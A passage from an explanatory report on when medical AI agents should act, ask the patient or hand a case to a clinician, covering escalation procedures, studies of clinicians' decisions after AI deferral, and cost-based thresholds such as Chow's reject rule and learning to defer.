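3. If the grade is red, DxDirector halts. It can still summarise the case, but it can't recommend more tests or interpret results.
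4. The system issues a card with the patient's main complaint, the latest facts, and the rules and thresholds that the case matched.
5. Control passes to a physician, and the model does nothing more until the physician explicitly acknowledges the card.
6. The system logs the inputs, the matched rules, the times and the acknowledgement.

To test the procedure, the researchers took 500 cases from medical datasets and added dangers to them, such as an alarming laboratory result. The supervisor caught 98.6% of the dangerous cases, and 92.5% of its red grades were correct. It also caught all ten real emergencies they tried. These are good results, but an added danger is probably easier to spot than a real patient's vague complaint. With only ten real emergencies tested, the true miss rate for them could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

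The required acknowledgement is the best part of the design because it shows whether a human has seen the alert. But it helps only if a missing acknowledgement triggers further action, and the published procedure gives no time limit or backup physician. A halted program does little harm on a hospital ward, where nurses are nearby, but for a patient at home, an agent that detects possible sepsis and then stops responding could be worse than one that continues. A symptom checker should stop diagnosing at that point but keep showing emergency advice.

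After an error, the log helps people work out what went wrong. Xu and colleagues planted errors in diagnostic records and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model, the physician or both were at fault. With records from language models other than DxDirector, it identified about 80% of the physicians' errors but only about half of the models' errors, and it often wrongly attributed errors to physicians. DxDirector's records, which mark who contributed each step, led to more accurate and more even-handed judgements.

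### Why the best moment depends on the queue

Horvitz and Paek designed a transfer policy that considers how long the user will have to wait, which a fixed rule such as "transfer after three failures" ignores. Their telephone directory used speech recognition to find one of more than 20,000 names and connect the call. The system succeeded in 45% of about 60,000 calls logged over roughly a year.

A call could have up to four steps, each beginning when the caller spoke. For each step, Horvitz and Paek trained one model to predict how the call would end and others to predict how long it would last, given each ending. The models were Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one thing depends on others. Each used information available by that point in the call, such as the recogniser's confidence scores, whether the same name kept appearing among its guesses, and how many times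 the caller had tried.

The table shows how often the models predicted the ending correctly on calls kept out of training. It leaves out callers who hung up.

| Step | Model | Always guessing the most common ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 73% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 54% |
| 4 | 82% | 59% |

The predicted durations were off by about 4 to 15 seconds on average, depending on the step and the ending.

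The policy uses these predictions to calculate the expected time until the caller gets through if they stay with the automated system:

T = Σ p(Hᵒ) × (t + w) + Σ p(Hᵃ) × t

Hᵒ stands for the endings in which the caller reaches a receptionist anyway, and Hᵃ for those in which the automated system succeeds. The variable t is the time the caller would still spend with the automated system before each ending, and w is the current wait for a receptionist. The program transfers the caller as soon as T is greater than w.

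The rule is easier to follow in a shorter form. If p is the total probability of ending up with a receptionist and a is the average automated time remaining, then T = a + p × w. Transferring is quicker when

w < a / (1 − p)

In the invented call below, the recogniser keeps getting the name wrong. For simplicity, a is 30 seconds throughout.

| Step | Probability of needing a receptionist anyway | Transfer if the wait is under |
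|---|---|---|
| 1. Recogniser is unsure of the name | 20% | 37.5 seconds |
| 2. Caller rejects its first guess | 50% | 60 seconds |
| 3. Caller rejects its second guess | 80% | 150 seconds |

The program transfers this caller at the first step if the wait is 20 seconds. If the wait is 50 seconds, it is worth letting the system try once more, and if it is two minutes, the program transfers the caller at the third step. A long queue is a reason to keep trying the automated system, but that reason weakens as failure becomes more likely, because the caller will have to queue anyway if the system fails.

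Horvitz and Paek replayed logged calls with assumed waits of 0 to 120 seconds. With no wait, the policy transferred everyone immediately. As the wait grew, it transferred fewer callers earlier than the old rules would have, but those callers still saved time on average. These figures cover only callers who eventually reached a receptionist, so they don't show how many successful calls the policy would have interrupted. The simulation also didn't test how real callers would react.

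At each step, the policy compares transferring now with staying with the old system to the end, and doesn't consider transferring later. It also assumes that receptionists always solve the problem. Horvitz and Paek outline a richer version that accounts for the caller's time and frustration, the receptionist's time, and the loss of a caller who hangs up. They lacked the data to run it, because they had no model of how long callers would wait in the queue before giving up.

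A symptom checker could use the same predictions, but minimising time would be the wrong goal. During a flu outbreak the queue would be long, so the rule would leave more patients with the agent, including some it was failing to understand. A delay is a minor inconvenience for a caller looking for a colleague's number, but it could leave a patient with a possible stroke permanently disabled. Red-flag cases should therefore bypass the calculation and go to the front of the queue, or straight to the emergency services.

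### Clinician review before release

The wait matters less if the clinician and the patient don't have to be available at the same time. Vedadi and colleagues tested this with g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical conversation system AMIE. It interviews the patient by text but is not allowed to give individualised medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A doctor reviews the case later and remains accountable for the decision.

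The program interviews the patient in three phases. It takes a history, then asks questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses, and finally reads a summary back for the patient to correct. A second component checks every reply for medical advice and can revise it up to three times. A third component drafts a message to the patient and writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format that lists what the patient reports (subjective), measurements (objective), likely diagnoses (assessment) and next steps (plan).

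The doctor sees the note and the draft message beside the full transcript and can edit both. They then send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

In the trial, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All the interviewers had to withhold advice, and experienced doctors reviewed the cases without knowing who had done each interview.

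| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The comparison is rather unfair to the doctors, who normally explain what they think as they go along and had no training in withholding their views. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against drawing conclusions about how the groups would perform in ordinary practice.

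Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation did in an earlier study. But independent doctors judged that the reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in only four of the 60 g-AMIE cases and made them worse in 13.

The high acceptance rate should also be interpreted cautiously, because the reviewers could only send the message or request a follow-up. In interviews, they said they wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case or contact the patient. Recommending more urgent care was a common edit for all three groups.

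Urgent cases are the main problem with this arrangement. The definition of individualised advice includes referrals, so if the program followed it literally, "go to the emergency department now" would have to wait for a doctor's approval. The delay is harmless when the patient is an actor, but a real service would need an exception for emergencies. In Google's later study of AMIE with clinic patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician supervised each conversation live by video call.

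### When nobody answers

Research on these agents rarely covers what happens if the clinician doesn't respond. In *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, Bailo, Carsana and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 sources on tools such as support chatbots and programs that flag likely abuse in hospital notes. Many sources recommended escalation to a human, but none set out a testable procedure with triggers, time limits, a fallback and a plan for failure, and none tested a handover in a working service. The review didn't cover hotlines' internal documents, so some services may have unpublished procedures of this kind.

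Calling someone back after a missed handover could put a survivor of domestic violence in danger. Bailo and colleagues point out that an abusive partner may monitor the phone, and that a notification or a visible trace of the conversation could provoke retaliation. The agent should therefore ask early whether it is safe to call, and at what number and time, and pass the answers on with the case.

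The best figures on unanswered cases come from CataractBot. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, followed its use over 24 weeks by 318 patients and relatives at an Indian eye hospital. If the patient's own doctor hadn't checked an answer within three hours, the program also sent it to a backup doctor. After six hours, it reminded both. They also received a list of overdue questions three times a day, a feature the doctors had asked for.

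Checking took 160 minutes on average, but 52% of medical questions went to the backup doctor, which under the three-hour rule means they had already waited more than three hours. Staff left 1.3% of medical questions (about 16) unchecked, compared with 25% (about 133) of questions about logistics, such as when to arrive for surgery.

In about 18 of these unanswered cases, staff had marked the chatbot's answer as wrong but never supplied a correction, even though the chatbot had told those users to wait for a better answer. Staff sometimes replied with a question, but the chatbot couldn't connect the user's answer to the earlier exchange and often responded with "I don't know". A handover therefore also needs a way for the clinician to ask the patient questions and receive the answers.

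Most of the unanswered logistics questions came in a surge on the day before surgery. The chatbot had no access to the surgery schedule, so people who asked about it got no useful answer and tried again. One relative asked when to come to the hospital and then tapped nine suggested questions. These extra questions added to the queue that was delaying users' answers. Connecting the chatbot to the schedule would probably have helped more than another reminder to staff.

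A small increase in demand can make waits much longer. Suppose one nurse is on duty at night and spends an average of 10 minutes on each case, so she can handle μ = 6 cases an hour. If λ cases arrive each hour at random times, the simplest queueing model gives an average wait of λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours. That is 20 minutes with four cases an hour and 50 minutes with five. Adding one false alarm every two hours to those five cases an hour would raise the average wait to 110 minutes.

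Horvitz and Paek's policy assumes that a single transfer barely affects the queue, which is reasonable for a large call centre but not for one nurse. In *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models*, Paek and Horvitz (2004) had earlier combined predictions of failed calls with models of call volume and service time. Before it launches an agent, a health service could use the same approach to work out how many staff it needs.

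Some GP practices that HSSIB studied limit the number of online requests they accept each day, to protect patient safety. The limit keeps staff from being overwhelmed, but patients who arrive after the practice has reached it have to find help elsewhere. An agent should tell them this at the start and say where else they can go. At night, it should offer a call back only if someone is on duty to make it.

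An urgent case needs a far shorter timetable than CataractBot's. A symptom checker might show emergency advice and alert the on-call clinician immediately, then alert a backup after two minutes. Clinicians would have to set the exact times. If nobody has accepted the case after five minutes, the agent should no longer ask the user to wait, and should instead write something like "No clinician is available. Call an ambulance now."

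## How well does a clinician decide after the AI has deferred?

When a clinician does accept the case, the patient's safety depends on what that person decides. Researchers have mostly estimated this without watching anyone take over from an AI. They collect two sets of answers to the same cases, one from the AI and one from people working alone. Then they simulate a team, using the AI's answer for the cases it would keep and the human's answer for the cases it would defer. If the AI keeps a share c of the cases, the result is

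team accuracy = c × (AI accuracy on kept cases) + (1 − c) × (human accuracy on deferred cases)

The human accuracy in this formula comes from people who worked without an AI. The simulation therefore assumes that a person who is told the AI has abstained decides as they would have without it.

If a simulation wrongly assumes that clinicians are as accurate after a deferral as they are working alone, the error is easy to overlook. Suppose the AI keeps 90% of cases and gets 95% of them right, and clinicians working alone get 62% of the rest right. The simulated team scores 91.7%. If the deferral itself lowers the clinicians' accuracy to 55%, the real team scores 91.0%. The difference looks negligible, but all the additional mistakes affect the patients the AI was least able to help.

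### A test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all of them in hospital medicine. The clinicians read 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem often caused by pneumonia, heart failure or the lung disease COPD. A patient may have several of these conditions or none, and each has its own standard treatment, so a clinician has to make three decisions per patient. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

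Each clinician worked through nine cases online. The first three came without AI and provided the baseline. For the other six, a model used chest X-rays and health records to score each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers had identified at least one score as misleading in three of these six cases. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading scores, and saw the rest. Before continuing, this second group had to confirm that a deferral implied no opinion either way and that they should make their own assessment.

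The table covers only the conditions with misleading scores.

| | Working alone | Misleading score shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Misleading scores made clinicians significantly worse on all four measures. Deferral, which hid these scores, stopped the extra overtreatment but did not reduce the undertreatment. Clinicians missed 42% of the treatments patients needed, significantly more than the 31% they missed with no AI. Treatment accuracy was also 7 points lower than with no AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

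The preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which recovered almost completely. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the rise was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues put treatment first because it is what affects the patient. That is reasonable, but it makes the result less firm than one based on the main outcome. The baseline cases also always came first, so clinicians may have prescribed less as they tired. Where the AI's scores were mostly right, missed treatments fell slightly in the later cases, which is some evidence against this explanation, although those clinicians had good scores to help them.

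Overall, deferral was still probably the best of the three options. On the 107 of 135 predictions that were mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% with every score shown and 83% with deferral. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives roughly 73% for clinicians alone, 75% with every score shown and 77% with deferral. Whether a hospital should accept that trade-off depends on how the harm from a missed treatment compares with the harm from an unnecessary one. Jabbour and colleagues think a missed treatment may be more harmful in these patients.

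### Why a deferral might lead to undertreatment

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. Deferral removes the advice that would lead to a commission error, but a clinician can still make an omission error.

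Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" to mean that the AI had found nothing, despite the check on their understanding. Or they may have focused on the scores they could see and overlooked the conditions whose scores were hidden. If the screen shows 85 for pneumonia and a deferral for heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind, and the clinician may prescribe antibiotics and leave out the drug for heart failure. The study does not show which explanation is correct.

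A monitor that uses entropy defers when the predicted probability is close to 50%. If 8% of patients have a condition and the model is well calibrated, a patient whose case is deferred is much more likely than average to have it. In a real system, a clinician who reads a deferral as "probably not" could therefore be treating it as evidence against the condition when it is evidence for it.

The researchers also compared groups of clinicians but didn't test the differences for significance. Misleading scores lowered treatment accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians, who have longer training. Longer training didn't seem to protect against the effect of deferral, since missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among the others.

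Earlier experience with decision support tools seemed to help more. After a deferral, missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used such a tool, but by only 2 points among the 78 who said they had. People who have seen these tools fail may know not to read anything into a deferral. However, the experienced group was also older and had higher proportions of men and physicians, and "decision support tool" could mean a simple drug alert as well as an AI model.

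### A case where deferral helped

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found the opposite effect in a conservation task. They asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 images that the AI had deferred on, with one of four messages. The researchers chose the images so that the AI's own guess was right for half of them.

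People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when they saw only "AI model deferred", a significant improvement. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the message as a sign of a difficult image and looked harder, but didn't measure this.

Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy. When the guess was wrong and came without a deferral notice, people were 8.7 points less accurate than with no message. When it was right, they gained only 5.1 points. People and the AI tended to have difficulty with the same images, so a correct guess mostly confirmed what people already thought, while a wrong one often led them to the wrong answer.

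The two studies' results may differ because of what people could still see after the AI deferred. The Serengeti task had one question per image, so when the AI deferred without giving a guess, participants had nothing else on the screen to rely on. The hospital clinicians had three questions and could still see answers to some of them. An agent that hands over a transcript without a diagnosis resembles the Serengeti task, while one that lists two likely conditions and says it is unsure about a third resembles the hospital study. This explanation is a guess, since the participants and the stakes also differed. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their specific results would hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

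### The mix of cases matters too

A clinician on duty sees a stream of deferred cases, and the mix of cases can affect each decision. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first showed in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral can skew this mix. They set three deferral methods to pass on about 10% of a collection of chest X-rays. The methods deferred 38% to 48% of the images in the rare class, which made up 3% of the training data.

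Next, 226 people without special training sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When half of the images were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, they classified only 62% of the smooth ones correctly. After giving the same answer many times in a row, people seem to have started to distrust it and switched when they shouldn't have.

For a nurse receiving mostly false alarms, this would mean escalating some patients who are fine. By contrast, research on airport screening and mammography suggests that people who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. Pesenti and colleagues did not find that pattern, but their participants were sorting galaxies rather than looking for danger. A health service should watch for both unnecessary escalations and missed cases.

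### Taking over a conversation

The hospital results don't transfer directly to a symptom checker. The clinicians in Jabbour's study read written cases about patients who already had X-rays and blood tests, and no patient was waiting for their answer. A clinician who takes over a chat has much less information but can ask the patient for more. The researchers also chose which scores to hide by comparing them with the known diagnoses. A deployed agent can't make that comparison, so it will hand over many cases it had right and keep some it had wrong. A handover may also come with no AI opinion, or with a complete draft reply.

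Even a transcript with no AI prediction can steer the clinician through the agent's questions. If the user with the dead arm has spent five minutes discussing the arm, the clinician may keep asking about it and forget to ask about speech, which would be an omission error.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues studied handovers to 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026). Of 2,069 patients, two-thirds first spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot called PreA. It wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read for an average of 15 seconds before seeing the patient. Consultations then lasted 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 without the chatbot.

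In a pre-planned analysis, the researchers checked whether the reports changed the specialists' decisions. A classifier barely beat chance at telling from the clinical notes which patients had used the chatbot, and the notes showed no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment between the two groups. This is some evidence that doctors were not copying the reports wholesale. It is weaker evidence that they weren't copying errors, because a few copied mistakes would hardly show up, and doctors had left the relevant part of the notes blank in roughly a quarter to a third of the PreA cases examined. PreA also interviewed everyone assigned to it, not just patients it was unsure about, so the trial didn't test what happens when a chatbot says it is deferring.

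Reviewing a draft seems to be harder than it looks. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four of the replies contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to address them adequately. A clinician's approval is therefore an unreliable safeguard, even when the clinician knows that the task is to check the draft.

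Vedadi and colleagues found that the doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's cases consistently corrected invented details in the notes. But independent physicians approved of the reviewers' final decision in only half of the cases. They usually objected that the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately. The reviewers found the work tiring, and g-AMIE's long notes probably added to the effort. No comparison group reviewed the same transcripts without an AI draft, so it is unclear how much the drafts influenced the reviewers.

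Experience only partly protects a reviewer from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Real tools may be wrong less often, but a long run of good drafts could build the same trust in a doctor who approves an agent's replies all day.

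### Could better wording or training help?

A clinician who reads "The model defers to you" learns who has to decide, but not which conditions are still possible. A message such as "Heart failure not assessed. It has not been ruled out" might be harder to mistake for a negative result. The SBAR card for the user with the dead arm similarly lists what the agent has not asked. Jabbour and colleagues tested only one wording, so we don't know whether another would reduce missed treatments. Bondi and colleagues compared different messages, but tested them on volunteers looking for animals, not on clinicians.

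Making clinicians consider every condition may not be enough. Jabbour's survey asked them to rate the likelihood of all three diagnoses, including the deferred ones, and they still missed more treatments. It listed the treatments as checkboxes, which clinicians could leave blank. A form could require a yes or no for each treatment, though this is also untested.

Whether a doctor forms a judgement before or after reading the agent's draft may matter more than how the draft is worded. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an earlier design by Ma and colleagues, which estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right about a case. If it is the person, the program either withholds the AI's recommendation or shows it only after the person has made an independent judgement. A reviewing doctor could likewise read the transcript and note a level of urgency before opening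 the agent's draft. This would take longer, though, and drafts are largely meant to save time.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training, so that clinicians remember to consider the conditions the AI has left to them. They didn't test it, and the short check before their survey evidently wasn't enough. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they are trained in AI, but that work is about using the AI's advice rather than deciding without it. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly mixed, which also still needs a trial.

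Such trials need not be expensive. Clinicians typically took about 20 minutes to complete Jabbour's survey and received a $50 gift card. A health service could therefore test two versions of a handover message on its own staff before using either with patients.

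## How should the agent choose between acting, asking and handing over?

The agent shouldn't hand over every message it has doubts about, because a clinician who takes over a case spends time on it and may still get it wrong. Asking a question is less of a burden, but it uses up some of the user's patience. Acting on a wrong interpretation can do far more harm than either. To weigh these options, a developer can score how bad each possible outcome would be. An option's expected loss is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the option. The agent then takes the option with the lowest expected loss.

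### Chow's rule

In the simplest case, the program can only answer or decline to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for this choice. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and declining costs c. If the model's top intent has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The program should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than c, which is the same as

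p > 1 − c

If declining costs 0.08, the program answers only when p is above 0.92.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from any confidence limit how much worse a wrong action is assumed to be than the fallback. Rasa's example limit of 0.7 makes sense only if a wrong action is about 3.3 times as bad as the fallback. That may be about right for a bank's chatbot, but missing a case of appendicitis is surely worse than asking three or four extra questions.

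In a later version of the rule, from *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty for declining can differ from one input to the next. In another, from *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), different mistakes can have different penalties. The program calculates the expected penalty for each possible answer and declines if even the lowest is higher than the penalty for declining.

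Triage needs this last version because under-triage usually does more harm than over-triage. In the invented example below, the penalties are 1,000 for advising routine care in an emergency, 20 for sending someone to the emergency department unnecessarily, and 8 for a handover.

| Chance of an emergency | Advise routine care | Advise emergency care | Hand over | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
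| 0.5% | 5 | 19.9 | 8 | Routine care |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 8 | Handover |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 8 | Handover |
| 70% | 700 | 6 | 8 | Emergency care |

With these costs, the agent should advise routine care only when the chance of an emergency is below 0.8%, but it can advise emergency care once the chance exceeds 60%. A limit on entropy can't reproduce these two thresholds, because entropy doesn't depend on which outcome is more likely. A limit of 0.4 would let the agent reassure the patient in the 5% case, where the entropy is 0.20, but stop it from giving the correct emergency advice in the 70% case, where the entropy is 0.61.

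### Horvitz's thresholds for asking

Chow's rule doesn't include asking the user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) added that option for LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

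Horvitz gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1, where a higher number is better. The utilities below are invented.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, asking has an expected utility of 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), doing nothing has 0.4p + (1 − p), and filling in the appointment has p. The program needs only two thresholds to choose the option with the highest expected utility. It does nothing when p is below 29%, asks when p is between 29% and 89%, and fills in the appointment when p is above 89%.

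The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying, so the program needs to be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the program should act at a lower probability. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a directly chosen threshold still implies a set of utilities.

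LookOut could also take a smaller action when it was less certain. If it couldn't identify the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a symptom checker that can't distinguish a cold from mild flu could give advice that fits both. LookOut also had the option of doing nothing, but a symptom checker would hand over to a clinician instead, because a person who has reported a symptom is waiting for a reply.

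### Adding the handover

Suppose that a wrong action costs 100, a handover costs 8 and a question costs 1. The question clears up the doubt 7 times in 10, after which the agent acts with a 1% chance of error. The other 3 times, the agent hands over. The expected cost of asking has three parts:

- the question itself, which costs 1
- the remaining risk of error, which costs 0.7 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.7
- the handovers after failed questions, which cost 0.3 × 8 = 2.4

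Asking therefore has an expected loss of 4.1, about half that of an immediate handover. Acting has an expected loss of 100e, where e is the chance that the agent's current interpretation leads to a wrong action. So the agent should act if e is below 4.1% and ask otherwise.

The table adds two variations. In the possible emergency, a wrong action costs 1,000, and a question costs 5 because a delay could harm the patient. In the busy clinic, a handover costs 20 and the other costs are the same as in the ordinary case.

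| | Ordinary case | Possible emergency | Busy clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Question | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Handover | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Expected cost of asking | 4.1 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Act if the chance of error is below | 4.1% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Otherwise | Ask | Hand over | Ask |

In the possible emergency, asking costs 14.4 and a handover only 8, so the agent should hand over straight away unless its chance of error is below 0.8%. Making the question free wouldn't change this. Even after a helpful answer, the remaining 1% chance of error would cost 10, which is more than a handover. In general, a question is worth asking before a handover only if

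q < r × (h − εL)

where q is the cost of the question, r the chance that it clears up the doubt, h the cost of a handover, ε the chance of error after a helpful answer, and L the cost of a wrong action. When εL is greater than h, as it is here, no question is cheap enough.

In the busy clinic, the agent acts on interpretations with a 4.1% to 7.7% chance of error, which it would have asked the patient about in the ordinary case. The patient is no safer than before, and the agent takes more risks only because the staff are busy, much as Horvitz and Paek's telephone directory kept callers with the automated system when the queue was long. If both changes apply at once, asking costs 18 and a handover costs 20, so the agent would question a patient with a possible emergency when it should be calling a clinician. Letting such patients skip the queue would prevent this by keeping their handover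 cost at 8.

The result also depends on how users react to the question. In the ordinary case, a question is worth asking if it works more than one time in seven. But if one user in 20 gives up when asked, and losing a user costs 60, asking costs about 6.9 and most of its advantage over a handover is gone.

The costs are judgements. Only the ratios between them matter, because multiplying them all by ten would not change the agent's choice. A cost of 1,000 for a wrong action and 8 for a handover means that the service would accept up to 125 unnecessary handovers to prevent one wrong action in a possible emergency. Clinicians and patients can discuss a number like that more easily than an entropy limit, though they and the people who pay for the clinicians may well disagree about it.

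### What happens if the probabilities are wrong

These calculations need calibrated probabilities. GPT-6 Sol gave its answers to medical exam questions an average probability of 97.3%, but only 82.7% were right. In the ordinary case, an agent with the same gap would estimate the expected loss from acting at 2.7 and act instead of asking. The actual expected loss would be 17.3, more than twice that of a handover.

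The probability must also cover the whole action. A classifier may assign a 99% probability that a message reports breathing difficulty, but the agent's chance of giving the wrong advice at the end of the questionnaire could be far above 1%.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. A symptom checker could likewise use a stricter threshold for any complaint on which its model tends to be overconfident, if there are enough examples to measure the overconfidence.

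### When a stricter limit makes things worse

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) sets out when raising the confidence limit helps an agent that makes too many mistakes. Suppose a model handles 300 cases, 100 in each of three confidence bands, and gets 60 right in the low band, 90 in the middle band and 80 in the high band.

| Cases the agent accepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three bands | 76.7% |
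| Middle and high | 85% |
| High only | 80% |

Rejecting the low band raises accuracy, but rejecting the middle band as well lowers it, because the model was more accurate in the middle band than in the high one. Doku calls this an inversion. The theorem is that accuracy on the accepted cases never falls as the limit rises if, and only if, no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. The proof takes a few lines, since the accuracy at any limit is a weighted average of the accuracies of the bands above it. Doku describes the condition as straightforward and focuses more on explaining why it fails.

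Structural uncertainty comes from having too little data, for example about a rare diagnosis. Contextual uncertainty comes from something the model has no information about, such as a change in the world since its training. A symptom checker trained in 2019 would have had data on thousands of coughs, so a confidence signal based on the amount of data would have stayed high even after COVID-19 changed what a cough might mean.

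Doku tested this on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the confidence signal. For new users, dropping the least certain quarter of the predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. When the model had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, dropping the least certain tenth reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping a quarter raised it to 1.035. Some people's tastes had changed, and the number of past ratings could not be used to tell whose.

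Readjusting the limits on recent data didn't help. At a fixed share of dropped predictions, the error averaged 1.032 with readjustment and 1.028 without it. Moving a limit can't fix a signal that ranks the cases in the wrong order. Using the disagreement between five separately trained models worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with only one small reversal along the way. This evidence about changes over time comes from one collection of film ratings, so it is a reason to check a medical agent for the same problem but doesn't prove that the agent has it.

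The medical test in the paper involved no such change. A model sorted 10,000 hospital stays into 12 care pathways, and its accuracy rose steadily with confidence.

| Confidence limit | Share of cases accepted | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

The gate passes the theorem's test perfectly but would be of little use in practice. If a wrong pathway were as bad as a wrong action in the ordinary case above, the model could act only on the top 0.9% of cases, and staff would have to handle the rest. The theorem covers only how accuracy changes as the limit rises, not how many cases remain or whether the people who receive the rejected ones handle them any better.

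### Learning what the clinician is good at

So far, every handover has had the same cost, which would be right only if clinicians judged all complaints equally well. Suppose the cost of 8 consists of 3 for the clinician's time and 5 for a 5% chance of a mistake costing 100. A rash that the patient can only describe in words may be much harder to judge. If clinicians get it wrong 20% of the time, handing it over costs 23. An agent with a 15% chance of error should then keep the case if no question would help, even though it would hand over most other cases with the same chance of error.

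In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) developed "learning to defer", a way to train a model to take into account how well the person it hands over to is likely to do. They give the example of a melanoma detector that does badly on melanomas without pigment. Ordinary training with a reject option would teach it to pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

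During training, the model learns both a prediction and a decision s for each case, where s is 1 if it defers and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimises the loss (a measure of error) of the model and the human together:

total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × human's loss]

If the human's loss is the same on every case, the formula reduces to one with a fixed penalty for rejection, as in Chow's rule. Otherwise, the model learns to defer to the human on cases where the human is likely to do better.

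Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants and of health insurance patients. A second neural network, given some extra information, stood in for the human. In one experiment, they reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants, or about male patients, to make it unreliable for that group. The model that had learned to defer then handed over fewer cases from that group and more from the others. On the defendants' records, the combined system was more accurate than one with an ordinary reject option at every rate of deferral. The best combinations were also more accurate than either the model or the simulated human alone, even though the simulated human was less accurate overall than the model.

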